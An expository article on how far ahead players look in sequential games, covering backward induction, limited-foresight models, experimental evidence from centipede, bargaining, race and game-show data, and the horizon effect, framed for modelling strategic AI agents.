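# How many steps of look-ahead to assume when modelling strategic AI agents

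## Sequential games, backward induction and limited look-ahead

In a sequential game, players act in turn, and later players know what earlier ones did. Examples include chess, a firm setting a price before its rival responds, and two parties trading offers over a contract. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, usually predicts play in such games by backward induction, which starts from the last move, works out what the player there would do, and reasons back to the first. This method assumes that players can follow every line of play to its end, which nobody can do in most games of any size. Players instead look some distance ahead, judge the resulting position, and move. To predict their moves, a modeller must assume how far they look and what makes them stop, and different assumptions can lead to quite different predictions for the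 same position.

### The game tree, the ply and backward induction

A game tree contains all the ways a game can go. The root is the starting position, each branch is a legal move to a new position, and the tree ends in final positions. The rules give each final position a result, such as a win, a draw or a sum of money. A ply is one move by one player. The term avoids the ambiguity of "move", which chess players often use to mean a turn by each side, so "three moves ahead" can mean three plies or six. A player's look-ahead depth is the number of plies it considers from its current position, and its horizon is where that look-ahead ends in the tree.

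In game theory, a strategy names a move for every position in which the player might have to act, including positions the player never expects to reach. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponents' strategies. Players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium when they are all best responses to one another. This condition is rather weak for games played in turn. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, describe players who reconsider their plans whenever they have to decide, and a plan that looked fine at the start may contain foolish later moves that nobody would make when the time came. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such plans. Its strategies are best responses to one another from every position onwards, whether or not play ever reaches that position.

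Backward induction finds a subgame perfect equilibrium in any finite game in which all moves are visible. Rubinstein (1998) explains it using chess in the chapter *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Games*. Each final position gets its result as its value. At positions from which the game can last at most one more ply, the player to move picks the move with the best value for that player, and the position gets the value of that move. The same step is repeated for positions at most two plies from the end, whose successors all have values by then, and so on until the starting position has a value. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, a single number v(h) is enough for each position h. It is the largest v(h, a) over the legal moves a if the player whose gain v measures is to move, and the smallest if the opponent is. Together, the chosen moves form the equilibrium.

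### The nine-item game

In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices*, Rampal (2020) used a game called Avoid 9 in experiments. Two players alternately remove one, two or three items from a set of nine, and whoever takes the last item loses. The game is small enough to solve by hand.

Backward induction starts at the end of the game, where a player who faces one item has to take it and loses. A player who faces two, three or four items can win by leaving one. A player who faces five loses against correct play, because every legal move leaves four, three or two, and the opponent can win from each of these. A player who faces six, seven or eight can therefore win by leaving five. The player who moves first faces nine and must leave eight, seven or six, so the second player can always win by removing four minus the number the first player has just removed.

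| Items left | Player to move, if both play correctly | Winning move | Plies needed to see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loses | none | 1 |
| 2 | wins | remove 1 | 2 |
| 3 | wins | remove 2 | 2 |
| 4 | wins | remove 3 | 2 |
| 5 | loses | none | 3 |
| 6 | wins | remove 1 | 4 |
| 7 | wins | remove 2 | 4 |
| 8 | wins | remove 3 | 4 |
| 9 | loses | none | 5 |

The same game shows what subgame perfection adds. Suppose the first player always removes one item and the second always plays correctly. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium, since the second player wins and the first would lose with any other strategy too. They are not subgame perfect, however. If the second player mistakenly left seven items, the first player would still remove one, which leaves six and loses to correct play, although removing two would have won.

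The last column of the table is the one that matters for limited look-ahead. With four items left, a player removes three (one ply) and the opponent has to take the last item (two plies), so two plies of look-ahead are enough to see the win, and the same holds for two and three items. With seven left, the winning line is longer. The player removes two, the opponent leaves four, three or two, the player leaves one, and the opponent takes it: four plies. A player who looks only two plies ahead from seven items sees three possible moves and the replies to them, and none of these ends the game. Nothing in view tells the right move from the wrong ones. People do in fact err more often with six to eight items left than with two to four, as Rampal found. (Rampal counts foresight in stages after the current move, so a foresight of one stage is a depth of two plies.)

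A player needs these depths to see the win through to the end. A shallower player can sometimes find the right move by elimination, if it prefers an unresolved position to a certain loss. With two items left, one ply is enough to see that removing both loses at once, leaving only the correct move. With six left, three plies are enough to see that removing two or three lets the opponent force a win. Elimination no longer works beyond six items. At seven, three plies rule out only one of the two wrong moves, and at eight they rule out neither.

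### Why large games defeat the method

The nine-item game has 149 complete lines of play, but a player who works backwards needs to value only nine positions, because only the number of items left matters. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two plies gives about 1,200 lines, four plies about 1.5 million, and eight plies more than two trillion, with most of the game still to come.

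Rubinstein recounts that at the beginning of the twentieth century Zermelo proved a proposition that can be read as saying chess is a trivial game. A rule against endless repetition makes chess finite, so backward induction must assign the starting position a value of a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw, though we don't know which. But the proof assumes a player who can correctly calculate what follows from each possible move, and that takes too many steps for any human being.

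The size of the game tree does not by itself determine how far look-ahead can reach. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a computer proof that Othello ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has roughly 10^28 possible positions and 10^58 possible game records (estimated from about ten legal moves per position and 58 moves per game). The proof examined far fewer lines than that because it used alpha-beta search, a form of backward induction that skips a branch once it can no longer affect the result. It also explored far fewer positions than earlier work had predicted, though it still took a supercomputer. The solution is a weak one, meaning that it gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures it, but not the value of many positions that correct play never reaches. Takizawa notes that the superhuman programs that already existed for chess and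 Go do not solve those games; they play better than any person without looking ahead to the end of the game.

A solution to chess would also not tell us how people play. Rubinstein points out that a strategy that guarantees a draw may be a poor choice against a weak opponent who would lose to a riskier line. He describes actual chess players as checking a few likely scenarios and judging the position at the end of each, perhaps by counting pieces. He says they differ in how deep they look, which scenarios they pick and how they judge the final positions.

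That description is surprisingly hard to turn into a theory, even for one person with no opponent. Rubinstein considers a decision maker who can collect a reward or pass in each period, where the rewards grow over time, and who looks two periods ahead. One way to model him treats his next choice as something he predicts, as if somebody else were making it. He may then settle into alternating between passing and collecting, forgoing every other reward, because he expects that if he collected now he would pass next time, when the reward is larger. Another way lets him plan both periods freely, and then he collects every time. Rubinstein was satisfied with neither approach. The first has a player take his own future behaviour as given although he can influence it, and the second, once there are opponents, has him know their plans but not his own later moves. He concluded that "modeling games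 with limited foresight remains a great challenge". *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018) quotes this remark as the starting point for its own model. There has been progress since Rubinstein wrote, but no single model has taken over the general role that backward induction once had.

### What a model of limited look-ahead must specify

To make predictions with a limited look-ahead model, the modeller must specify the player's look-ahead depth; its horizon value, which is the value it assigns to a position at its horizon in place of the outcome it cannot see; its stopping rule, which determines when it stops planning and moves; and its beliefs about the other player's look-ahead.

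People usually ask about depth, but on its own it often predicts very little. Suppose a two-ply player faces seven items, as before. If it values all the positions at its horizon equally, it picks at random and is right one time in three. If it prefers small piles, it removes three and loses to a competent opponent. If it has learnt from experience that five items are bad for whoever must move, it plays correctly, and would do so with only one ply of look-ahead. An observer who saw only that last player's moves might well conclude that it had worked the game out to the end.

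The stopping rule matters because players can search to the same depth for different reasons. Suppose one player always looks exactly two plies ahead and another searches until it finds a sure win. With four items left, they look the same, since both stop after two plies and remove three. With eight left, the first player again stops after two plies and has no basis for choosing a move, while the second continues to four and finds the winning move. A depth measured in one position would therefore predict the depth in the other only for the first player. Rules that weigh the effort of further thought against the improvement it might bring predict other patterns. Turrini's model has no stopping rule. It takes as given the part of the tree that a player can see from each position, which may reach further along some branches than others, and values the positions at its edge by averaging the results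 of sample continuations.

Even a player who sees the whole game can use beliefs about the opponent to choose a move. From nine items every move loses against correct play, so backward induction gives the first player no reason to prefer one move to another. Suppose the first player knows that the opponent looks three plies ahead, avoids any loss it can see and otherwise chooses at random. If the first player leaves eight items, the opponent has a two-in-three chance of making a mistake. That chance falls to one in two with seven items left and to zero with six, because from six items three plies are enough to see every losing move. The first player should therefore remove one item. In the earlier work that Turrini builds on, players could not reason this way because they assumed that their opponents saw as much of the game as they did. Turrini gives each player beliefs about what the others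 see, how they value it and what they believe in turn. Rampal (2022), in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, likewise treats a player's foresight and the uncertainty about an opponent's foresight as separate assumptions. Both are distinct from a player's reasoning level, which counts how many times the player goes through "my opponent thinks that I think" and can be high even in a player who looks only a ply or two ahead.

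These components are easy to get wrong for AI agents, because a language model may write out a long plan and then choose its move on other grounds. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that language models playing a board game wrote out lines several plies deep, yet a myopic model predicted their choices better than one that used the whole written plan. The myopic model judges each move only by the position it leads to directly.

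## Measuring look-ahead depth and separating it from other limits

A language model may write out lines several plies deep but choose as if it had looked only one ply ahead. The depth that affects its choice is the useful one for predicting its moves. A player has look-ahead depth d at a position if its choice depends on what lies within d plies, and on anything further away only through the values it assigns at that horizon. An experimenter can test for this depth by changing payoffs. Changing a payoff beyond the horizon does not change the player's move if the horizon values stay the same, but a large enough change to a payoff within the horizon can.

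Researchers measure look-ahead depth in different units, counting stages, steps or a player's own moves, so published figures need converting to a common unit before they can be compared. Depth is also easy to confuse with other limits on play.

### What look-ahead depth is not

Look-ahead depth is probably most often confused with reasoning level. In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually choosing at random, without thinking about its opponents. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, a level-k player instead believes it faces a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true relative proportions.

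Suppose everyone in a large group simultaneously picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player picks 33 and a level-2 player picks 22. In a cognitive hierarchy with as many level-0 players as level-1 players, a level-2 player expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. Because everyone moves at once, players can look only one ply ahead, whatever their level.

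The reverse is true in the nine-item game. Take a level-1 player that sees to the end of the game and believes its opponent always moves at random. With seven items left, it expects to win every time by removing two, eight times in nine by removing one, and two times in three by removing three. It correctly removes two, and it also plays correctly from every other winning position, because a winning strategy works against any opponent. A level-5 player that looks two plies ahead and values all positions at its horizon equally can only guess. Mantovani (2012), in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*, points out that the depth of strategic thinking can vary across a game tree, which models built for simultaneous choices cannot capture. The level-k tests that researchers have given to language models therefore do not establish how far ahead those models look.

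Impatience differs from limited look-ahead because an impatient player still takes distant rewards into account. It multiplies a payoff t periods away by δ^t, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, a reward of 100 four periods away is worth about 6 now, so the player takes an immediate 10 instead. If the distant reward rises to 200, it is worth 12.5 now and the player waits. A player that looks only two periods ahead takes the 10 in both cases, and would do so even if the distant reward were a million. In the nine-item game, impatience does no harm because a late win is still better than a loss.

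Economists usually model random error with a quantal response rule. The player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in utility. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the player approaches perfect choice. Costly errors are therefore rarer than cheap ones. In a quantal response equilibrium, players also allow for each other's errors. A version for games played in turn, agent quantal response equilibrium, applies the rule separately at each decision.

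Random error can look like short look-ahead because it too can produce more mistakes early in a game. Suppose both players in the nine-item game see the whole tree, a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and λ is 3. The player to move then errs 11 per cent of the time with four items left and 17 per cent with seven. The earlier mistake reduces the chance of winning by less, because either side may still err later. By contrast, a player who looks two plies ahead and values all unfinished positions at that horizon equally never errs with four items left, but errs two times in three with seven. So a higher error rate further from the end of a game is weak evidence of limited depth, while a sudden jump at a particular distance from the end is much better evidence.

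Look-ahead depth can also be confused with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, because both are called horizons. METR's figure is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with 50% success. Those hours do not convert into plies. An agent can finish a programming job that would take a person all afternoon with very little look-ahead, by running the tests and fixing whichever error comes up next. A chess program can search many plies ahead and still be unable to do any office work.

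### Why one choice fits several depths

Suppose two players bargain over $5.00. The first player makes an offer. If the second refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the second makes an offer. If the first refuses that, $1.25 remains and the first makes a final offer. If the second refuses it, both get nothing. Backward induction starts with the final offer, when the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer $1.25, and keeps $1.25. The first player should therefore open by offering $1.25. Working this out takes six plies of look-ahead, counting each offer and each answer.

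A selfish first player who sees only two plies, and treats everything beyond them as worthless, offers almost nothing. A selfish player who sees four plies thinks that the second player could keep all of the $2.50, and so offers $2.50. A fair-minded player with full look-ahead might also offer $2.50, because it is half of the original sum. As the selfish player's depth increases, the offer rises from almost nothing to $2.50 and then falls to $1.25.

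Much of the experimental evidence against backward induction came from the centipede game, where the problem is worse. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or pass. *Checkmate* (Levitt, List and Sadoff, 2009) used a version in which stopping at once gives the first player $4 and the second $1. If the first player passes and the second stops, they get $2 and $8 respectively. The total keeps growing, and if both players pass every time, the game ends after six plies with $256 for the first player and $64 for the second. The player with the last decision earns $64 more by stopping than by passing, so the other player should stop one turn earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so backward induction predicts that the first player stops immediately.

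However, a first player can decide to stop immediately without working back from the end, because looking two plies ahead is enough if they assume the second player will take the $8. A player who passes may also have looked ahead, but passed out of generosity or because they expected the opponent to pass as well. In the experiment by Levitt and colleagues, first players who passed at the first decision earned $44.85 on average, against the $4 they could have had for certain.

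To test whether centipede choices reflected skill at backward induction, they recruited 206 players at two chess tournaments, including 26 grandmasters, and had anonymous pairs play the centipede game and two versions of a race to 100. In the race, players alternately add a number to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. The loser gets nothing, so there is no joint gain to protect, and the winning strategy works whatever the opponent does. Fifteen players made no mistakes in either race. Between them, they had ten chances to stop the centipede game at the first decision and took none. Two of them reached the last decision and both passed, although seeing that this costs $64 requires no look-ahead. Players who solved neither race before the last possible moment passed about as often as these fifteen. One grandmaster explained that he would have stopped against an enemy,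 but regarded his opponent as a friend he could trust.

The results of centipede experiments also vary a great deal between studies. Only 3.9 per cent of games in the experiment by Levitt and colleagues ended at the first decision, compared with 69 per cent in an earlier experiment by Palacios-Huerta and Volij. Both experiments used chess players, and Levitt and colleagues closely followed the earlier field design. *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game* (Crosetto and Mantovani, 2012) found that changing only how the experimenter displays the information can change when people stop. These results are a good reason not to infer look-ahead depth from centipede play.

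The race to 100 is a better test, but success in it must also be interpreted carefully. When players could add any number from 1 to 9, the winning totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on, and 57.3 per cent of pairs had a player on the winning path from the total of 10 onwards. When they could add 1 to 10, the winning totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 12.6 per cent of pairs had a player on the winning path from the total of 1 onwards. Both versions require ten moves by the winner, or 19 plies counting the opponent's replies, so a difference in look-ahead depth can't explain the gap. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the round numbers make the pattern easy to spot. A player who knows the pattern needs to look only one ply ahead to follow it.

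The players who had not found the pattern reveal more about depth. In the version with round numbers, nearly three-quarters of those who could still solve the game at 90 did so, which takes three plies (the move to 90, the reply, and the move to 100). At 80, which takes five plies, 24 per cent succeeded. At the middle totals, fewer than 10 per cent did, no better than guessing. Although many of these players were strong at chess, most apparently saw three plies ahead but not five in an unfamiliar number game.

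### Separating short look-ahead from fairness and luck

An experimenter can remove concerns about fairness from a bargaining game by replacing the opponent with a machine. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) ran a three-round bargaining game in which backward induction predicts a first offer of $1.25 and an equal split is $2.50. People offered other people $2.11 on average. They offered $1.84 to "robot" players, which they knew would play the subgame perfect strategy. After being taught backward induction, they offered the robots $1.22.

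These three averages can be used to roughly separate the causes. About 30 per cent of the total fall, from $2.11 to $1.84, came when there was no longer a human who could gain from a generous offer or reject a mean one. The remaining 70 per cent came with instruction, which changed neither the opponent nor the money. Johnson and colleagues similarly attributed most of the departure from equilibrium to limited computation and some of it to fairness. The division isn't exact, since instruction may also have hinted at the answer the experimenters wanted. But the results do show that people could do the calculation once taught how, so their original offers don't measure the furthest they were able to look ahead.

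Johnson and colleagues also recorded which amounts people looked at on a computer display, and for how long. Backward induction starts with the last round's amount, because the earlier values depend on it, but people did not look at the amounts in that order. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the offer, which could be $2.50 for several reasons. However, it only shows what people looked at, and someone can read a number and then ignore it.

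Mantovani (2015), in *Limited backward induction*, used a different method, which distinguishes how far ahead players look by the choices they make. He tested people on a modified Game of 21, a race game like the race to 100 with a lower target. In one condition, he added a small prize at a total where a player who had worked back from the end would not want to land. Players who can see the small prize but not the end of the game go for it, while those who can see the end leave it alone.

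In the nine-item game, for example, a player could earn a small extra prize for leaving exactly six items. With eight items left in the ordinary game, a two-ply player that values all positions at its horizon equally can only guess, so an observer learns little from a single correct move. With the prize, the two-ply player predictably removes two to collect it, then loses to a competent opponent. A player who sees four plies ahead makes the winning move, removing three, if winning is worth more than the prize.

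Most of Mantovani's subjects solved the game for the small prize before they solved it for the final one. Random error does not easily explain this order, because it gives players no reason to work out the nearer prize first. A small fraction of subjects played close to equilibrium, and a few tried to exploit their opponents' limited foresight. Across three different experiments, on a race game, a centipede game and network formation, Mantovani estimates that most subjects looked two to four steps ahead. The centipede figures are less reliable than those from the race game, for the reasons that Levitt and colleagues gave.

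### Separating short look-ahead from random error

People might look further ahead when much more money is at stake. *High-stakes failures of backward induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) studies 10,071 games from more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*, an American television show. Three contestants take turns spinning a wheel marked with multiples of 5 up to 100. After seeing the result of their first spin, each may spin once more and add the two numbers. The score closest to 100 without going over wins a place in a final for prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars.

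Backward induction tells the first contestant to stop at 70 or more. It tells the second, if already ahead of the first, to stop at 60 or more, because only one opponent remains. A first contestant who forgets about the third faces the second contestant's problem and will tend to stop too early, at 60 or 65. For the second contestant, looking one contestant ahead is the same as looking to the end. Short look-ahead should therefore distort the first contestant's choices and leave the second's alone. (One contestant ahead is two plies, the contestant's own decision and the next one's.)

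The first contestants did err in that direction. In difficult choices, where the first spin was close to the stopping threshold, they should have spun again 49.1 per cent of the time but did so only 23.3 per cent. The figures for second contestants were 46.3 and 39.7 per cent. For a typical recent prize, mistakenly stopping at 60 cost the first contestant $1,189 in expected winnings.

Klein Teeselink and colleagues fitted three models to 14,559 decisions. The first was an agent quantal response model with random error only. The second added omission bias, a preference for losing through inaction over losing through one's own action, such as spinning past 100. The third replaced omission bias with some probability that a contestant treats the next contestant as the last. For difficult choices, the table gives the actual rate of second spins minus the predicted rate, in percentage points.

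| Model | First contestant | Second contestant |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | −21.7 | +0.9 |
| Random error and omission bias | −10.4 | +11.2 |
| Random error and limited foresight | +0.3 | +1.4 |

Assuming omission bias improves the predictions for the first contestant but worsens them for the second, who faces the same risk of going over 100. Limited foresight fits the behaviour of both. The estimated probability of limited foresight is 41 per cent, ranging from about 32 to 50 per cent under other assumptions about risk and the value of the prizes. Across four periods, the estimate falls from 65 per cent in the earliest to 18 per cent in the latest. Learning probably explains the fall, but contestants may have learnt from earlier episodes to stop at 70, as the chess players learnt to use multiples of ten, without looking any further ahead than before.

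The 41 per cent could mean that 41 per cent of contestants always looked one contestant ahead, or that every contestant did so 41 per cent of the time. The data contain only one decision per contestant, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Klein Teeselink and colleagues also did not test every rival explanation. A first contestant who overestimates how often the others will make mistakes has less reason to spin again, however far ahead that contestant looks. When the researchers let the rate of random error differ between the first two contestants, the estimates suggested that first contestants did expect the second to err fairly often. Limited foresight, now estimated at 42 per cent, still improved the fit, but this tests only part of the rival explanation.

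*Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022) studies expected mistakes in an experiment without opponents. People divided one dollar between withdrawing at a known return and leaving it invested. In the second period, the investment offered either a high or a low return, and the person could take that return or a fixed alternative, which was worse than the high return and at least as good as the low one. In one set of problems, withdrawal paid 1.5 times the money, the high return was 2.2, the alternative was 1 and the low return varied between 0 and 1. Nobody has a reason to accept a low return below 1, so changing it should not affect the first decision.

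Changing the low return did affect the first decision for roughly 60 per cent of subjects. Those who consistently chose the better gamble when one was plainly superior invested, on average, 75 per cent of their money when the low return equalled the alternative and 49 per cent when it was zero. Yet mistakes in the second period were rare, and Chakraborty and Kendall had excluded the few people who made them repeatedly. Subjects hardly improved with practice, and they kept planning in the first period as though they might choose wrongly in the second, even though they continued to choose correctly.

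This result separates look-ahead depth from correct reasoning. Subjects responded to the low return in the last period, so they looked ahead to the end of the problem, but they mispredicted what they would do there. In the best-fitting model, people predict their own later choices with something like the quantal response formula, so they expect to choose correctly more often when the payoffs differ more. The estimates imply that subjects expected, on average, to choose correctly 75 per cent of the time. The model fitted better than five alternatives in both versions of the experiment, which had two periods (249 subjects) and three (251 subjects). Chakraborty and Kendall also rejected the idea that people ignore everything beyond a fixed point.

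They also found something like impatience, although all the money arrived at the same time. Every model they tried for the three-period problems fitted better when it gave less weight to payoffs further along in the problem, an effect they call cognitive discounting. For people like these, a model that assumes full attention up to a horizon and none beyond it is only an approximation.

The finding may not fully extend to longer games because, as Chakraborty and Kendall acknowledge, three periods may be too short for anyone's look-ahead to run out. In a longer game, the same people might both misjudge the moves they can see and fail to see later ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some failures of backward induction have causes other than a short horizon, but weak evidence that horizons do not exist.

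### What choices, look-ups and field data can establish

Researchers can estimate a range for a player's look-ahead depth by observing the same person's choices at different distances from the end of a game. The game should preferably be winner-take-all, so that generosity doesn't affect choices, and unfamiliar enough that nobody knows its pattern. Researchers have estimated planning depth in four-in-a-row from choices at many positions, and Rampal compared limited foresight with rival models in the nine-item game. The resulting estimate applies to that person in that game and may not hold in another, as with the grandmasters who could not solve a race to 100 until near its end.

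Look-ups can set an upper limit on how far ahead a player looked. If the amounts change from game to game and stay hidden until a player opens them, a player who never opens the last amount cannot have used it. Opening it, however, does not prove that the player used it. Look-ups are most useful alongside choices, as in the bargaining experiment, where they help to explain an offer that could have more than one cause.

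Field data can show that errors persist when the stakes are high, and can be used to estimate how common a particular kind of short look-ahead is in a population. They cannot show how far any individual looks ahead if each person makes only one decision. In *The Price Is Right*, they also distinguish only between looking ahead to the next contestant and looking ahead through the whole game, because the game is too short for other possibilities.

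Estimates from choices, in the laboratory or the field, also depend on an assumption about the horizon value. In the television model, myopic contestants ignore the third contestant entirely. If they instead vaguely expected another contestant and aimed slightly higher as a result, the same decisions would imply a different share of myopic play.

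## How a player values positions beyond its look-ahead

Look-ahead depth alone predicts a player's move only when the results within that depth determine the choice, for example when all moves but one lose immediately. Otherwise the modeller also has to supply values for the positions where the look-ahead stops, called horizon values. The player can then reason backwards from these as it would from the results at the end of a game.

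Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, gives a small example with no opponent. A person can accept 2 or move on to a further choice between 0, 1.5 and 3. Moving on is worth 3, because the person can then pick the 3. But someone who sees only the first choice has to guess what moving on is worth, and could reasonably guess anything from 0 to 3. They accept the 2 if their guess is below 2 and move on if it is above 2.

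### Four ways to value the unseen part

The simplest approach is to treat the horizon as the end of the game. Gabaix and colleagues (2006) used a version in which people evaluate the rest of a problem as if it ended right away. This is reasonable when payoffs build up along the way, as in a series of sales, but when the only payoff comes at the end of the game, it gives all unfinished positions the same value.

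A scoring function rates each position by features visible without looking further ahead. Chess programs, for example, have traditionally added up the values of the pieces. A good scoring function can make up for a lack of depth. The myopic model that best predicted language models' moves in a board game evaluates moves only by the score of the next position.

The player can also average the outcomes it cannot see. Turrini's model averages over sample continuations, and Rampal's limited foresight equilibrium uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. A cautious player can instead assume the worst outcome.

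These choices matter a great deal in the nine-item game when a player looks two plies ahead with six, seven or eight items left. If the player assumes the worst, it can only guess, because it could still lose from every position at its horizon. If it instead averages over random play by both sides from there on, it finds the winning move in all three cases. With seven items left, for example, it estimates a 50 per cent chance of winning if it leaves five, 44 per cent if it leaves six and zero if it leaves four.

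### The same depth with opposite predictions

The problem is even clearer in the centipede game. One version has four plies, and taking ends the game. Taking at the first ply pays 0.40 to player 1 and 0.10 to player 2, written (0.40, 0.10). Taking at the second, third and fourth plies pays (0.20, 0.80), (1.60, 0.40) and (0.80, 3.20), respectively. If both players always pass, they get (6.40, 1.60).

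Suppose player 1 looks two plies ahead and believes that player 2 values the unseen part of the game by the same rule. Player 1 sees its own choice and player 2's reply, but not the three outcomes that could follow two passes. Player 1 expects player 2 to pass only if player 2 values those outcomes at more than the 0.80 that player 2 could take immediately.

| Rule for the unseen part | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 | Expected reply | Player 1's move |
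|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth nothing | 0 | 0 | take | take |
| Worst outcome | 0.80 | 0.40 | take | take |
| Average of the three outcomes | 2.93 | 1.73 | pass | pass |
| Midpoint of best and worst | 3.60 | 1.80 | pass | pass |

With the same depth of look-ahead, player 1 passes if it averages the unseen outcomes and takes if it assumes the worst of them. The difference comes from how player 1 thinks player 2 values those outcomes, not from player 1's own caution. Even the worst unseen outcome gives player 1 a payoff of 0.80, twice what it gets by taking, so it would pass if it expected player 2 to pass too. A cautious player 1 would therefore pass if it believed that player 2 averages.

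Changing the depth to one ply or three changes neither prediction. The averaging player still passes, and takes only when it can see all four plies. The cautious player takes at every depth, as backward induction predicts.

### Ke's model

Ke's model covers the whole range between assuming the worst and assuming the best. It describes one person making a series of choices in a decision tree, which is a game tree with a single player. The choices end in lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, and a sure payment counts as a lottery too. The person looks ahead perfectly for κ stages and assigns each position there the value of its best option, as in backward induction. Beyond κ stages, a position with n options a₁ to aₙ has the value

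U(a) = f⁻¹( (1/n) Σ f(U(aᵢ)) ),

where f is an increasing function. If f(u) = u, this is an ordinary average. The more convex f is, the closer the value comes to the best option, and the more concave it is, the closer the value comes to the worst. Ke counts the stages after the current choice, so κ stages are a depth of κ + 1 plies.

Ke derives this formula from axioms about which trees a person prefers. The standard ones are that the person can rank all trees consistently and judges lotteries by expected utility. Another is that someone who can solve every tree of a certain depth can also solve all shallower ones, so we can tell where perfect look-ahead ends. Beyond that point, preferences remain consistent and the ranking of lotteries stays the same.

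The other axioms concern how the person judges the unseen part:

- Replacing any branch with a better one makes the whole better, even if the person would never have chosen that branch.
- Combining a good set of options with a worse set gives something in between.
- Adding a step with only one option changes nothing.
- Slightly changing the value of the lotteries only slightly changes the value of the tree.
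- Options in a smaller group get more attention. The person therefore likes a tree with "win" on one branch and "draw or lose" on the other at least as much as one with "draw" on one branch and "win or lose" on the other.

A fully rational person would violate the first of these axioms, since improving an option they would never choose should not matter to them. There is some evidence that it does matter to real people. In Chakraborty and Kendall's investment experiment, a return that subjects would later reject still affected how much they invested. However, subjects expected to choose correctly about 75 per cent of the time, whereas equal weights on two options would imply 50 per cent. Ke's equal weights therefore probably understate how well people expect to choose, at least in short problems.

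The weights are equal at each choice, so final outcomes can have different weights. In the centipede example, suppose player 1 applies Ke's formula to both players' payoffs. After two passes, the outcome in which player 1 takes next gets a weight of one half, and the two later outcomes get one quarter each. With f(u) = u, the unseen part is worth 2.60 to player 1 and 1.40 to player 2, so player 1 still passes. With the more cautious f(u) = −1/u, the unseen part is worth only 0.67 to player 2, so player 1 takes. If all three outcomes had equal weights under the same f, it would be worth 0.87 to player 2, and player 1 would pass. Two models with the same depth and degree of caution can therefore predict opposite moves if they weight the outcomes differently.

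In principle, an experimenter can recover both the look-ahead depth κ and the valuation rule f, but this requires many choices by the same person. The depth κ is the greatest depth at which the person always values a tree as highly as its best outcome. To learn about f, the experimenter can ask what sure payment the person considers as good as a choice between 0 and 1 that lies beyond their look-ahead. Someone who takes a plain average would name 0.5, and a more cautious person would name less.

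With fewer choices, depth and optimism are easy to confuse. Ke imagines someone who can take a taxi to a building or drive along a road where only the nth exit is the right one. Reaching the right exit is worth 2 and any other exit 0. Anyone who drives will find the right exit, but may not realise this at the start. Suppose Ann has κ = 3 and takes a plain average, while Bob has κ = 0 and the optimistic f(u) = u². If the third exit is the right one, Ann values driving at 2 and Bob at 0.71. If it is the sixth, they both value driving at 0.25. If it is the tenth, Ann values driving at 0.016 and Bob at 0.06, so if the taxi is worth 0.03, only Bob drives, although he looks less far ahead.

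People in Ke's model also change their plans without expecting to, because they see further into the tree as they move through it. In the earlier example, a player can accept 2 or move on to choose among 0, 1.5 and 3. One stage before that choice, a player who averages the unseen options values moving on at 1.5 and plans to accept the 2. On reaching the choice, the player sees the 3 and moves on to collect it. A model fitted to people's reported plans may therefore predict their later choices badly, even if the reports are honest.

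### When a deeper search gives a worse move

A player that looks further ahead has to value a different set of positions, and if it values them badly, its move can get worse. Ke gives an example, shown here with numbers. One option leads to a choice between 3 and a further choice between 2 and 4.4. The other leads to a choice between 2 and 4. Suppose the player values any choice beyond its look-ahead by averaging the alternatives. With κ = 0, it values the options at 3.1 and 3, chooses the first and ends up with 4.4. With κ = 1, it values them at 3.2 and 4, chooses the second and gets only 4. With κ = 2, it sees everything and gets 4.4 again.

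Programmers of game-playing software found a similar problem, which Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. Suppose a chess program searches six plies ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. Sacrificing a rook would delay the loss of the queen to the eighth ply, beyond the program's search. The program therefore counts only the loss of the rook, so it makes the sacrifice and then loses the queen as well. A five-ply search would not have detected the threat, so the program would have had no reason to give up the rook. Berliner also described the reverse error, in which a program takes a gain too early because its search is too short to show that the gain will still be available later.

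Programs reduce the horizon effect with quiescence search, which continues beyond the normal depth while captures or checks are pending and scores a position only once it has settled. The effect is useful evidence for predicting a player's moves, because a player with a fixed search depth tends to make pointless delaying moves when a loss is about to come into view. A player that extends its search in unsettled positions makes such moves less often.

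Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that deeper search can make decisions worse throughout a game, not just in the particular positions where the horizon effect occurs. He considered games without draws in which every position where the choice matters has m correct moves and n wrong ones. A program searches to a fixed depth, scores the positions there with some errors, and works backwards assuming best play by both sides. For almost every pattern of errors, and all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct move approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random, as the search gets deeper.

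Nau's proof requires a regular tree, scoring errors that are independent and equally common everywhere, and a search that stops before the end of the game. If the search reaches the end, the program has the actual results and plays correctly.

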